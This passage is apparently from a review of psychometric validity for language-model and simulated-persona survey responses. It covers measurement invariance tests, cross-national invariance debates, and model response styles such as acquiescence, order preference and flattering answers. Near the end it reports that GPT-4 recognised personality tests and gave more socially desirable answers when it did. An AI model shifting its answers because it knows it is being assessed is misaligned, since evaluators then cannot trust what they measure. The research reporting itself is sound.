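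The groups can differ on the trait even when invariance holds, but this is a problem for anyone who wants to replace survey respondents. If scalar invariance holds, the scale no longer explains the gap, and the most likely explanation is that GPT-4o-mini gave its personas the wrong amount of guilt. Passing an invariance test makes such an error easier to identify but doesn't make the simulated trait level correct.

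Individuals can also be compared in the digital study, because each simulated respondent was given the age and gender of one participant. People's scores and simulated scores on the matching subscales correlated between .20 and .34. The simulated scores for communicating online correlated .30 with people's scores for communicating, but .35 with their scores for solving technical problems. Since the personas contained only age and gender, these correlations can reflect only differences that those two variables predict. They provide little evidence that the simulated subscales measure separate abilities.

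#### How much the two passes establish

The study did not test thresholds. GPT-4o-mini answered every questionnaire under three prompts, and the researchers averaged its three answers to each item. Two answers of 4 and one of 3, for example, become 3.67, which is not a response category. The researchers then used the linear factor model, which has intercepts but no thresholds. If GPT-4o-mini avoids the end categories but its average answer at each trait level stays close to people's, the estimated intercepts could be similar even though the categories mean different things in the two groups.

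Averaging also removes some of the random variation from the simulated answers, and the researchers had no equivalent step for people. This may have contributed to the drop in model fit at the residual step, where the CFI fell to .000 for the shame questionnaire and .390 for the anxiety questionnaire. Comparing raw averages of rating items requires residual invariance as well as scalar invariance. The two passes therefore justify, at most, comparing trait means estimated by a factor model, but the researchers compared raw scores.

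The two questionnaires were also built using simulated answers. After experts had screened a pool of draft items, GPT-4o-mini answered them, and the researchers used exploratory factor analysis of these answers to decide which items to keep. They looked at the structure of people's answers only after that. The invariance test reused the simulated data that had helped to choose the items. This favours a clean structure in the simulated group and makes the first steps of the test easier to pass.

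This kind of selection works on correlations, so it does not directly explain why the intercepts were similar. The small number of items is probably part of the reason. At the scalar step, each trait mean can account for one difference in intercepts. The number of real constraints is therefore the number of items minus the number of factors, which is 6 for shame and 8 for anxiety but 19 for digital confidence. With three items per factor, biases can look like a difference in the trait without being very uniform.

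Judging by the chi-square statistic, the intercepts were probably not quite equal even in the two studies that passed. If they were equal, constraining them to be equal would raise the statistic by about one per constraint by chance. It rose by about 36 for the 6 constraints on the shame questionnaire, 45 for the 8 on the anxiety questionnaire and 645 for the 19 on the digital one. These differences are approximate because the statistics include a correction for non-normal answers. The inequality was much smaller per item on the shame and anxiety questionnaires than on the digital one.

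The researchers suggest that GPT-4o-mini reads items in a standardised way, close to the meaning most people share, so questionnaires developed on simulated answers transfer to people better than the reverse. That is possible, but the new questionnaires also differed from the old ones in length, subject and number of answer categories (seven, compared with five and six), and four studies cannot separate these explanations. A useful next step would be to develop items on one simulated sample and test them on another, using single answers and the ordinal factor model.

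GPT-4o-mini's intercepts sometimes differed even between its personas. On the climate questionnaire, equating the intercepts of simulated men and women lowered the CFI from about .82 to .64. People also show gender differences on some items, so this isn't necessarily an error, but the simulated differences may not match the human ones. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, which had four models answer a depression questionnaire, found gender bias in particular items, and the pattern of bias differed from the one in people. A researcher therefore can't assume that one correction for a model will suit all its personas.

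### Other questionnaires and newer models

Few other studies have tested for scalar invariance. In one, Qian Shen and Yu Han (2026) gave standard depression and anxiety questionnaires to open-weight language models. According to *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026), Shen and Han found high internal consistency, a poor fit to the human factor structure and a failure of scalar invariance.

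Chidichimo and colleagues at the company Artificial Societies tried to run an ordinal test on nine language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but could not complete it. The test needs respondents in every category, because a threshold between two categories that nobody uses could be anywhere. On items from the European Social Survey, all nine models left out categories that people use. On one immigration item with eleven positions, people used all of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol used only positions 6 to 10. Chidichimo and colleagues say this shows limited use of the scale and leaves invariance unassessed. Still, the problem remains in newer models, whose answers here varied too little for the test that would diagnose it.

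Most other studies address only the configural question, and their answers conflict. Wang (2025), in *Exploring the Psychometric Validity of AI-Generated Student Responses*, generated 2,000 student personas with GPT-4o and reproduced the structure of a questionnaire on academic motivation. Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, compared five models on a 44-item questionnaire about how students learn. Gemini 2 Flash came closest to the expected dimensions, but they also found discrepancies. In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*, the models followed the trends on individual items but had trouble reconstructing the structure of the questionnaire. One successful replication is therefore little evidence that another model, or the same model on another questionnaire, would succeed.

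Good agreement on broad scores can also hide failures on single items. *Not Yet*, by Wang, Zou and colleagues, compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 with 1,559 people on one personality inventory and 7,204 on another. The models did well on broad traits and worse on single items. The paper explains that if a model answers too low on one item and too high on another for the same trait, the average looks right. The errors would not cancel in the same way if somebody shortened the questionnaire or replaced a few items.

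Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, largely ruled out the possibility that odd use of the categories also causes the structural differences. They compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a large American survey, on 52 attitude items. They estimated correlations between the underlying responses y* rather than the ticked numbers, and still found a distorted structure. Correcting the thresholds would not repair it, because the attitudes themselves are correlated differently in the simulated sample.

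Chidichimo and colleagues found a related pattern in a US Census Bureau survey. Among people, items on the same subject correlated about .20 more strongly with each other than with items on other subjects. For the four models with usable estimates, the difference was between −.09 and .07, so the items barely separated into distinct traits in the models' responses.

#### Training a model on human trait scores

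Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, tried to solve the problem by starting from the trait instead of a description. They calculated five trait scores for each of 15,775 people from their Big Five answers. They then trained small additions to two open models so that the models receive a person's five scores as numbers and predict that person's answer to each item. To simulate a respondent, they drew five scores from the human distribution and sampled an answer from the model's probabilities for 1 to 5.

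This design addresses Borsboom's second condition directly, because the five numbers exist inside the system and changing them changes the answers. The training also rewards the model for matching the probability of each human answer at a given trait level. Measurement invariance requires these probabilities to be equal, so successful training would do more than make the averages similar.

The researchers measured success with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares the loadings a of one group with the loadings b of another:

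φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

On items left out of training, the coefficient was about .85, roughly double the value for ordinary prompted personas. On a different Big Five questionnaire it was about .80. By convention, .85 marks fair similarity and .95 equivalence. The coefficient does not depend on the overall size of the loadings. If people have loadings of .8, .7 and .6 and a model has .4, .35 and .3, it equals 1, although metric invariance fails. Because the formula does not include intercepts, even a value of 1 would not show that means can be compared.

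Milano and Marocco acknowledge some circularity, because the trait scores come from the same questionnaire and the correlations between traits are copied from people. As a more independent check, they gave the simulated respondents questionnaires on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination that were not used in training. In each case, the Big Five trait found most relevant in research on people was related to the answers in the expected direction. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that simulated answers can depend on something like the human trait. The evidence concerns correlations because the researchers think questionnaire developers need information about structure, not item means.

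### What the mean of a simulated sample describes

Even if a factor model fits both people and simulated respondents, the trait mean it estimates has a different meaning for each group. In a survey of people, the mean describes a population from which the researcher drew individuals separately. Simulated respondents all come from one language model, whose parameters are fixed after training. The researchers behind the British studies report this objection from a correspondent, who called it a category error to treat the randomness of a model's output as differences between individuals. They add that the objection may undermine the use of ordinary statistical tests on simulated data.

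The trait level of simulated respondent i from language model m can be written as

ηᵢₘ = uₘ + dᵢ + eᵢ

where uₘ is what all respondents from that model have in common, dᵢ is the contribution of the persona and eᵢ is random variation. Adding respondents averages out e and gives a more precise figure for the personas, but u is the same in every row of the data. The usual standard error, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, does not include any uncertainty about u.

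Suppose, using invented figures, that respondents from the same model differ with a standard deviation of 1, and that the part they share differs between models with a standard deviation of 0.3. For 300 respondents from one model, the usual standard error is 0.06. If their mean is used to estimate the mean for language models in general, the true standard error is √(0.3² + 1/300), or about 0.31. The 300 respondents estimate that general mean about as precisely as 12 respondents who each come from a different model. With 30,000 respondents from one model, the equivalent number is still about 12.

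If the researcher only wants to describe GPT-4o-mini with these personas and prompts, u is part of the quantity being estimated and this calculation doesn't apply. The small standard error is then correct, but the claim is limited to that model and setup. A failed invariance test is likewise good evidence about the model that produced the answers. A passed test does not cover the next release, which may have a different u and different intercepts.

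The shared part can also include a habit of using the scale in a particular way. If GPT-4o-mini shifts all its answers up by the same amount, the factor model includes that shift in u, along with any real difference in the trait. Meyer and colleagues, discussed under response styles, attribute much of the apparent personality of language models to such habits.

Using many models helps, although they are not independent either. Sühr and colleagues point out that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of which descend from a few originals, and that nobody has said what a representative sample of them would be. In the analysis of the questionnaire for language models, the repeated runs were weighted so that each model counted once, which reduced the 375 rows in each half of the runs to an effective sample of 25. The factor analysis was then repeated without each developer in turn.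 Most factors hardly changed, but the verbosity factor depended largely on OpenAI's four models, and its congruence fell to .611 without them.

With personas, the mean also depends on d, which the researcher often chooses. In one of their two methods, Wang and colleagues set the trait level in the prompt, using nine levels of adjectives from "extremely" low to "extremely" high. The trait mean of such a sample depends mainly on how many prompts the researcher writes at each level. Milano and Marocco draw their trait scores from the human distribution, so the simulated trait mean is meant to equal the human one before the model answers any items. If these samples matched people on average, the match would reflect the design. With demographic personas, the researcher supplies only facts such as age, gender and ethnicity, and the mean depends on what the language model infers from them about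 the trait.

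## The view that scalar invariance is too strict a requirement

Many critics of the strict position are researchers who compare countries, and accepting it would require them to give up many of their field's rankings. Their arguments concern people, but a researcher who wants to compare people with a language model without establishing scalar invariance needs arguments of the same kind.

Much of the dispute is about the index of emancipative values, which the political scientist Christian Welzel created to measure support for autonomy, choice, equality and voice. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense*, Rudnev (2016) recalls trying to test a related index across countries and finding so much non-invariance that the estimation never converged, but he still defends the test. In a reply that Rudnev posted as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel objected that scholars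 who put "internal coherence" first often reject measures with strong "external linkages", meaning correlations with the variables they should be related to.

The argument then moved to a journal, where Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) called non-invariance an overstated problem in *Non-Invariance?*. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) replied that several of their key arguments were conceptually and statistically incorrect.

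### Human groups often fail the test

The Satisfaction With Life Scale has five items, such as "I am satisfied with my life". Swami, Stieger and colleagues (2025), in *Life satisfaction around the world*, gave it to 56,968 adults in 65 nations and 40 languages. They tested 72 national groups, because some nations answered in more than one language. A similar case is a 12-item measure of trust in scientists, which an international team gave to 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalysed those data. The table gives the change in fit at each step:

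| Questionnaire | Groups | Fall in CFI, metric step | Fall in CFI, scalar step | Rise in RMSEA, scalar step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 72 national groups | .022 | .108 | .050 |
| Life satisfaction | 40 languages | .015 | .087 | .047 |
| Life satisfaction | 3 gender groups | .002 | .003 | .001 |
| Life satisfaction | 3 age groups | .001 | .008 | .009 |
| Trust in scientists | 68 countries and regions | .006 | .029 | .013 |

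Swami and colleagues found that all five life satisfaction items had invariant loadings and intercepts in only seven of the 72 national groups. They also cite a review in which 10 of 11 earlier cross-national studies found at most metric invariance. Critics can fairly say that a requirement most international comparisons fail is not much use.

But the same five questions passed the test for gender and age, so it can be passed, and the failure across nations is somewhat informative. The least invariant item was "The conditions of my life are excellent". Swami and colleagues suggest that people in some nations may think one can be satisfied without excellent conditions. If so, a nation's low average on that item partly reflects what its people think satisfaction requires.

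### Ceilings, floors and cut-offs

Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) argue in *Against the Mainstream* that much of the failure of invariance tests comes from the limits of rating scales. A group whose average is near the top of a scale has little room to vary, so its items correlate differently from those of a group near the middle, even if both groups understand the questions in the same way. They say they have shown this with both mathematical proof and data, and conclude that a failed test is inconclusive.

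A two-item example reproduces the effect. Both items use a five-point scale, and the underlying response equals the trait, as in the earlier threshold example. Everyone has thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on the first item. The second item is easier to agree with, so each of its thresholds is one unit lower. The trait has a mean of 0 in group A and 1.5 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Group B's average rating is 1.32 points higher than group A's on the first item but only 0.89 higher on the second, where group B already averages 4.82 out of 5. The slope of the ratings on the trait falls from 0.96 in group A to 0.70 in group B on the first item, and from 0.85 to 0.30 on the second. A linear factor analysis would find unequal loadings and intercepts, although the two groups have identical thresholds.

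This is a good argument against the linear version of the test but a weaker one against requiring invariance, because the ordinal factor model reproduces these data with the same thresholds in both groups. A researcher who suspects a ceiling effect can fit that model and check whether invariance still fails. Even if a failed linear test is inconclusive, it doesn't show that the groups are comparable.

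The cut-offs are another weak point. In the trust data, the scalar step lowered the CFI by .029 and raised the RMSEA by .013 when Yang and Ma applied survey weights, and by .028 and .015 when they did not. Under the version of Chen's rule that rejects invariance only when both limits are exceeded, the weighted analysis passes and the unweighted one fails. Yang and Ma rejected scalar invariance in both. Swami and colleagues set limits for the scalar step of about .010 for the CFI and .015 for the RMSEA. They then accepted a partial scalar model that held only two items equal across nations, even though its CFI was .014 lower and its RMSEA .029 higher than the metric model's.

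Although the cutoff is arbitrary, the bias may still be large. Whether means can be compared depends on how far the bias shifts them, and neither index measures that.

### How much the rankings change

Yang and Ma compared countries' raw averages with averages estimated by alignment, a procedure that allows for non-invariance while keeping differences in item parameters small. The two rankings had a rank correlation of .971, but 62 of the 68 countries changed position, by a median of three places and at most 15.

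Most of this movement came from using fewer items rather than from alignment itself. Alignment gave acceptable results for only two of the questionnaire's four dimensions, so the aligned score used six items, while the original used 12. When Yang and Ma compared raw and aligned scores for the same six items, the correlation rose to .995. Thirty-six countries still changed position, but the median change was one place and the largest was 11. The original finding that people with more populist attitudes to science trust scientists less also disappeared with the aligned score. Here too, the estimate differed significantly between the 12-item and six-item scores, but not between the raw and aligned versions of the six-item score.

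Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, reached a similar result with far more data, from 546,954 respondents to the European Social Survey across 39 countries and 11 rounds. The measures of trust in other people and in political institutions both failed the test of scalar invariance across countries. Even so, countries' raw averages correlated at .98 or higher with their aligned scores in every round.

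Agreement was sometimes much worse over time within one country. For political trust, the correlation was .904 in the United Kingdom and .786 in Belgium. A likely reason is that trust differs less between survey rounds than between countries such as Denmark and Bulgaria, so the same amount of bias makes up a larger share of the differences. The life satisfaction study offers less support than the .92 agreement between its two rankings of nations suggests, because both rankings came from methods that adjust for non-invariance, not from raw averages.

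Bratt also found a case where the test missed a problem. During the pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust fell sharply in those countries and recovered when the interviewers returned, probably because people give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer. Alignment flagged 6.9% of the item parameters for social trust as non-invariant in that round, fewer than in the round before (7.6%) or after (11.4%). One would expect this if the change moved all the items together. Critics take the case as evidence that the test deserves less authority, but it is equally a warning about raw averages, which were visibly wrong in those countries.

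### When item biases cancel

Raw averages may still be comparable when scalar invariance fails, because upward bias in some items can cancel out downward bias in others. Robitzsch and Lüdtke, whose criticism of the strict position Bratt discusses, think that item biases are often spread symmetrically around zero. They also question whether it is a problem at all if the gap between groups differs from item to item. They argue that the average gap over a fixed set of items is still well defined, just as researchers can report a drug's average effect even though it helps some patients more than others. Dropping the items that behave differently changes what the questionnaire measures, so they want a reason from the subject matter for doing it.

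The average gap is well defined, but it may describe little beyond the questionnaire itself. In the earlier example, the gaps between the model's and people's average answers on the three items are 0.90, −0.10 and 0.10, so the average gap is 0.30. Without the first item, it is zero. A researcher can truthfully report that the model scored 0.30 higher on this questionnaire, but the claim that it has more of the trait depends entirely on whether the first item belongs in the questionnaire.

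In the simulations in *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups*, unequal intercepts substantially changed both the difference between average scores and the chance of a significant result, whereas unequal loadings had only small effects. Robitzsch and Lüdtke are not persuaded by such studies, because whoever writes a simulation decides in advance which items are biased. Their objection is reasonable, since simulations show that biases can fail to cancel but don't show how often this happens in real questionnaires.

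Welzel and colleagues add that country averages come from large samples, in which individual errors even out. Bratt objects that this works only for random errors, not for an error that everybody in a country shares.

### Judging a score by what it predicts

The critics' most ambitious proposal is to replace the invariance test with a different standard, under which a measure of values is good if countries' scores are related to other things, such as democracy, as theory predicts. In *The mismeasure of culture*, Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025) support a change of standard by pointing out that invariance testing grew out of concerns about fairness when institutions use tests to make important decisions about individuals, and that comparing societies is a different task.

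Welzel and colleagues also treat their index as a formative measure, one that its components define. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, which a researcher can measure by adding up units of beer, wine and spirits even though people who drink more beer may not drink more wine. Sokolov (2021) explains in *Comparability of Formative Measures* that such a measure does not need strongly correlated items, so the usual factor analysis cannot test it. Meuleman and colleagues reply that Welzel's group gives too little theoretical reason for treating values this way and does not discuss the drawbacks for validation. Even a formative total needs comparable components. For example, a unit of wine has to contain the same amount of alcohol in both groups.

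Meuleman and colleagues also argue that validation against outside variables itself assumes comparable measurement. In the life satisfaction study, for example, national groups that felt more financially secure were also more satisfied, and financial security explained about 10% of the variance between groups. But people rated their own financial security, so a national habit of giving favourable answers could raise both averages and produce some of the correlation.

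A strong correlation may also come from only part of an index. According to *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018), Welzel's index is not invariant across countries and mixes several value dimensions that relate differently to political outcomes, including effective democracy.

Still, outside criteria such as democracy provide some evidence about countries' averages. If biases varied at random among 68 countries, they would weaken the relation between average values and democracy. A strong relation therefore suggests that the biases are modest or that they are correlated with democracy.

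### Whether the defence carries over to language models

The argument about ceilings is the one that applies best to language models. Some models' answers bunch in a few categories, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did on the immigration item, and this can distort a linear test. The ordinal model used to correct this in human data is harder to apply to language models because it needs answers in every category.

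The high correlations between raw and adjusted scores are weak evidence that people can be compared with one language model, because they describe the order of many countries, and this comparison depends on a single difference between means. Suppose a survey measures 68 countries perfectly and adds one model whose true score equals the average country's but whose observed score is two standard deviations too high. The correlation between true and observed scores across all 69 is still .97. Bratt makes the same point about countries, and checked scatterplots for this reason.

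Whether biases cancel depends on how much the items have in common. If the biases of k items have a standard deviation of s and correlate ρ with each other, the bias in their average has a standard deviation of

s √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Suppose the item biases have a standard deviation, s, of 0.3 points. If they are independent, the bias in the mean of 12 items has a standard deviation of 0.09. If they correlate .5, it is 0.22, and with 300 items it is still 0.21. For people in different countries, separate translations and local meanings are plausible sources of fairly independent biases. A language model's misreading of particular words could also produce such biases. But averaging would not remove a tendency that affects every answer.

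One exception is a scale on which half the items are reverse-keyed. If a model adds half a point to every answer, reverse-scoring those items cancels the bias. This recovers the right average only if the model's answers also follow the trait, since a model that agrees with everything scores at the midpoint. A tendency to give the more flattering answer does not cancel, because it shifts scores in the same way as a real trait difference.

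Averaging over several models could help if their tendencies ran in opposite directions, but models with similar training may well share them. A tendency that all models share cancels when researchers compare models with each other but remains in full when they compare models with people.

#### An outside criterion for a model

For a model that answers as itself, the obvious criterion is behaviour, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kovač and colleagues, who found correlations below .3 between the values models expressed and their choices in a donation task. It also cites an earlier benchmark, STONIC, in which the median rank correlation between a model's answers to a values questionnaire and its free-text responses to situations was .04.

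Simulated respondents are harder to check against an outside criterion. A survey researcher can test whether anxious people see a doctor more often, but a simulated respondent has no medical records. If the researcher asks the model how often the persona sees a doctor, the answer comes from the same source as the anxiety score. An outside criterion would have to come from the people whom the personas describe. For instance, a researcher could test whether simulated anxiety scores predict how often those people see a doctor.

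Even then, a strong correlation would not justify comparing means, because adding one point to every simulated score changes the mean but not the correlation. The researcher would also have to check whether people and simulated respondents with the same score have the same expected number of visits, and a match is easy to misread. By Sočan's result on total scores, if scalar invariance holds and omega is .88, two groups that differ by one unit on the trait should still differ by 0.12 units at the same score. A perfect match in prediction would then suggest that a bias is cancelling out this difference.

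#### How GYROval uses the debate

GYROval is a benchmark that places language models on two dimensions from Welzel's and Ronald Inglehart's research on values: sacred versus secular, and obedient versus emancipative. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options, and scored the share of choices that fell on one side. When they discuss whether human measures transfer to models, they note that Welzel rejects strict invariance requirements and that his index fails scalar invariance even across human populations.

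The failure of scalar invariance among countries does not justify comparing a model's score with a country's, because it does not show how large the bias between people and models is. A model compared with Sweden or Nigeria would be subject to whatever bias separates those two countries, plus its own. The model's items also differ from the survey's, and its score is a share of choices, which is a raw average. Tse and colleagues show that comparing raw averages requires residual as well as scalar invariance.

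Didenko and colleagues had no people answer the scenarios, and they limit their claims to how models rank relative to each other. The rankings agreed well above chance across topics, roles, two languages and two temperature settings (temperature controls the randomness of a model's output), even where absolute scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. This supports the critics' view that rankings can be informative when absolute scores are not. However, a shift of that size would be a serious problem for anyone comparing a model's average score with a human average.

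The benchmark may also have a bias that adding more items cannot remove. An automatic check could identify the option that counts towards the score in 141 scenarios, and that option came second in 129 of them. The main run kept the order fixed. An earlier pilot had found no substantial order effects, but its sample and effect sizes are missing from the records. If a model tends to choose whichever option comes second, its score rises on nearly all of these scenarios.

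## Response style as the explanation

A preference for whichever option comes second is a response style, because it affects the answer regardless of the options' content. If language models have strong response styles, much of the gap between their average ratings and people's may be unrelated to the trait being measured. Researchers have mainly looked for tendencies to agree, avoid the end categories, choose the midpoint and give the socially desirable answer.

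### What each habit does to the thresholds

A respondent who habitually agrees has lower thresholds throughout, and so chooses each higher category at a lower level of the trait than other people do. A respondent who avoids the end categories has a lower first threshold and a higher last one. One who prefers the midpoint has a wider category 3, because the thresholds on either side of it are further apart.

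The table applies each habit to the human thresholds from the earlier example, for two groups with trait means of 0 and 1. Both groups have a trait standard deviation of 1, and the sizes of the shifts are invented.

| Habit | Thresholds | Mean rating, trait mean 0 | Mean rating, trait mean 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 3.00 | 3.93 |
| Agreeing | −2, −1, 0, 1 | 3.48 | 4.32 |
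| Avoiding the ends | −2.5, −0.5, 0.5, 2.5 | 3.00 | 3.69 |
| Preferring the midpoint | −1.5, −1, 1, 1.5 | 3.00 | 3.78 |

Agreeing raises the average in both groups. The other two habits don't change the average of a group in the middle of the scale, but they pull the higher group's average towards 3. A researcher who checks a model on a topic where people average near the midpoint could therefore find no bias, even though the same model would score too low on a topic where most people agree.

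Avoiding the ends of the scale can also make a model appear to share some people's opinions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with respondents to the European Social Survey, and includes an artificial model that always picks the midpoint. This model has no opinions, but its answers are closer to those of people who answer less extremely, so it will seem to agree with any group whose members answer moderately.

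Social desirability lowers the thresholds of flattering statements and raises those of unflattering ones, and the shift is larger for statements that people approve or disapprove of more strongly. Once researchers flip the reverse-keyed items, these shifts look much like a trait difference. A habit of agreeing instead raises the scores on forward-keyed items and lowers those on flipped ones.

### Separating the trait from a habit of agreeing

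Meyer and colleagues used this difference between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items to measure the habit. They describe a respondent's answer x to an item as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait expressed on the same scale, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The habit is b, which is positive for a respondent who leans towards the high end of the scale and negative for one who leans towards the low end. This is a simple version of the linear factor model in which every loading is 1 or −1 and each respondent's habit moves the intercepts of all items equally.

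Before any flipping, a respondent's average answer is θ + b on the forward-keyed items and 2m − θ + b on the reverse-keyed ones. Subtracting one from the other removes the habit, and adding them removes the trait:

trait = m + (forward mean − reverse mean)/2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed items of a five-point scale, whose midpoint is 3. Its estimated trait is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8. If people also have an average trait of 3.4 but no bias, a researcher could make the model score higher or lower than them by choosing the items. The model scores 0.8 points above people on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, and 0.8 points below them on one with only reverse-keyed items, because its 3.4 becomes 2.6 after flipping.

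The same reasoning shows whether traits or habits account for more of the differences among respondents. Traits push the forward and reverse averages in opposite directions, and habits push them in the same direction. If each average covers enough items for the noise to be negligible, the correlation between them is

ρ = (σ²_b − σ²_θ)/(σ²_b + σ²_θ)

where σ²_b and σ²_θ are the variances of the habit and the trait. The habit's share of the total is (1 + ρ)/2.

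Across the five personality traits, the correlation ranged from −.82 to −.69 among the 20,993 people and from +.61 to +.81 among the 56 language models. Response habits therefore accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people but 81–90% of the variation between models. Excluding the five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items lowered the models' correlations slightly, to between +.55 and +.74.

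A model could also agree with both kinds of item because it overlooks a "not". This does not seem to be the main cause, since the correlations hardly changed when the researchers kept only reverse-keyed items without a negation.

These shares describe differences among models, not the gap between models and people. If every model added 0.8 points to every answer, this habit would not vary among models and its share would be zero, even though every model's forward-keyed average would be 0.8 points too high. The share is also higher when models have similar trait levels, as these did, with most trait estimates near the midpoint.

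The size of the bias matters more for comparisons with people. On an index that averages the bias across several questionnaires and tasks, the average person scored 0.09 and the models scored between 0.15 and 0.99. The bias was larger on measures of willingness to take risks (0.51 on average) than on measures of personality (0.30). Meyer and colleagues suggest this may be because the models' training data contains more about personality tests.

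Their formula assumes that all items are equally easy to agree with. If most statements in a questionnaire are mild, a model can sensibly agree with both kinds of item, and the formula counts this as a habit of agreeing. The formula also has no term for avoiding the ends of the scale or preferring the midpoint. A model that answers 3 to every item therefore gets a bias of 0 and a trait score of 3, the same as a model with no response habit and an average personality. Some of the trait estimates near the midpoint could have arisen this way.

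### High reliability from a shared habit

Cronbach's alpha changes if each respondent adds a constant to all their answers, unless the constant is the same for everyone. Meyer and colleagues found that such differences between respondents account for nearly all of the apparent reliability in their sample of models.

One study compared 29 measures of personality and risk-taking in language models and people, including tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The tasks' equivalent of reverse-keying is making the risky choice option A in some problems and option B in others. The share of reverse-keyed items correlated −.95 with the average correlation between items among the models, but only −.41 among people. The models' alpha was between .85 and .96 on measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, but their correlations between items fell to about zero on balanced measures. On one task their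 alpha was −.52.

If models differ mainly in their response habits, balancing a scale's forward- and reverse-keyed items should greatly lower the average covariance between items. Two items keyed in the same direction have a covariance of σ²_θ + σ²_b, where σ²_θ is the variance between models in the trait and σ²_b is the variance in their habits. A forward-keyed item and a flipped reverse-keyed one have a covariance of σ²_θ − σ²_b. For neuroticism, habits accounted for about 84% of the variation between models, so setting the total to 1 gives σ²_b = 0.84 and σ²_θ = 0.16. With ten forward-keyed items, the average covariance is then 1.00. With five of each kind, 20 of the 45 pairs have a covariance of 1.00 and the other 25 have one of −0.68, so the average is 0.07.

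A high alpha on a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items may therefore show only that each model has a consistent response habit. The pattern held in all ten ways the researchers presented the items, with correlations from −.83 to −.95.

### Which models have the habit, and in which direction

The size of the bias was only weakly related to model size among the 46 open-source models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters. Its correlations with the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −.14 to −.25, and none was significant. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, had about half the bias of the open-source ones (0.23 against 0.48 on the index). Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was roughly twice as large on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, but greater capability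 seems to reduce the bias without removing it.

Some models also leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. Meyer and colleagues doubt that the cause is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, because this should make all models agree too much. Each model's response style was stable across similar questionnaires but less stable between questionnaires and tasks, so a measurement from one may not apply to the other.

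Other research also finds no common direction of response bias across models. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested older models and found that they generally did not reproduce the human tendency to agree. When the wording invited agreement, the smaller of two Llama 2 models agreed slightly more and the larger agreed clearly less. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current models still have strong preferences, some for "yes" and others for "no".

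Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on about 38,000 question variants, most of them about how to classify passages from legal documents. In English, all five accepted a proposed classification less often when they had to answer yes or no than when they chose between two named options. Humans tend to do the opposite. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

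The published counts suggest that the models became more willing to reject the classification when asked whether they disagreed with it. Braun instead concludes that they prefer the word "no", whatever it means. With named options, Llama 3.1 8B rejected the classification 479 times. When asked whether it disagreed with the classification, so that "yes" meant rejection, it said yes 2,004 times. The other four models also rejected the classification more often in this version.

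The order of the options can produce apparent agreement. If "strongly agree" comes last, a model that prefers later options will tend to agree with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items alike. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that every model it tested favoured the option labelled "A". When answers were averaged over all possible orders, those of base models were nearly uniform, so most of their apparent opinion came from the order. Didenko and colleagues conclude from later research that these preferences are clearly large but their direction is disputed.

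*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the categories on rating scales shifted average answers toward the later options by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. If this preference for later options is equally strong in both orders, either order alone biases the average by about 0.4 points.

Meyer and colleagues also reversed the response scale, and the pattern of reliability remained. This does not rule out an order preference. Reversing the scale for every item would make a model that prefers later options appear to disagree instead of agree, but the models would still differ from one another by as much as before.

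### Flattering answers

The forward–reverse method counts flattering answers as part of the trait, so the 10–19% of the variation between models that Meyer and colleagues do not attribute to habit may reflect flattering answers as well as real trait differences.

The first clear evidence of this bias came from Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied the number of questions in each prompt. With one question at a time, GPT-4's average scores on the five traits ranged from 2.87 to 3.64. With 20 at a time, neuroticism fell to 2.02 and the four more desirable traits rose to between 3.74 and 4.41. The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations. GPT-4 recognised a personality test from five questions more than 90% of the time, and telling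 it that it was taking one affected its answers in a similar way to adding questions.

Rewording the questionnaire so that every item was reverse-keyed reduced GPT-4's shift from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. A habit of agreeing would have pushed scores on those items in the undesirable direction, so it cannot explain the remaining shift. Meyer and colleagues presented each item separately in their main analysis, the condition in which Salecha and colleagues found the least flattering answers. This could be another reason Meyer and colleagues' trait estimates were so close to the midpoint.

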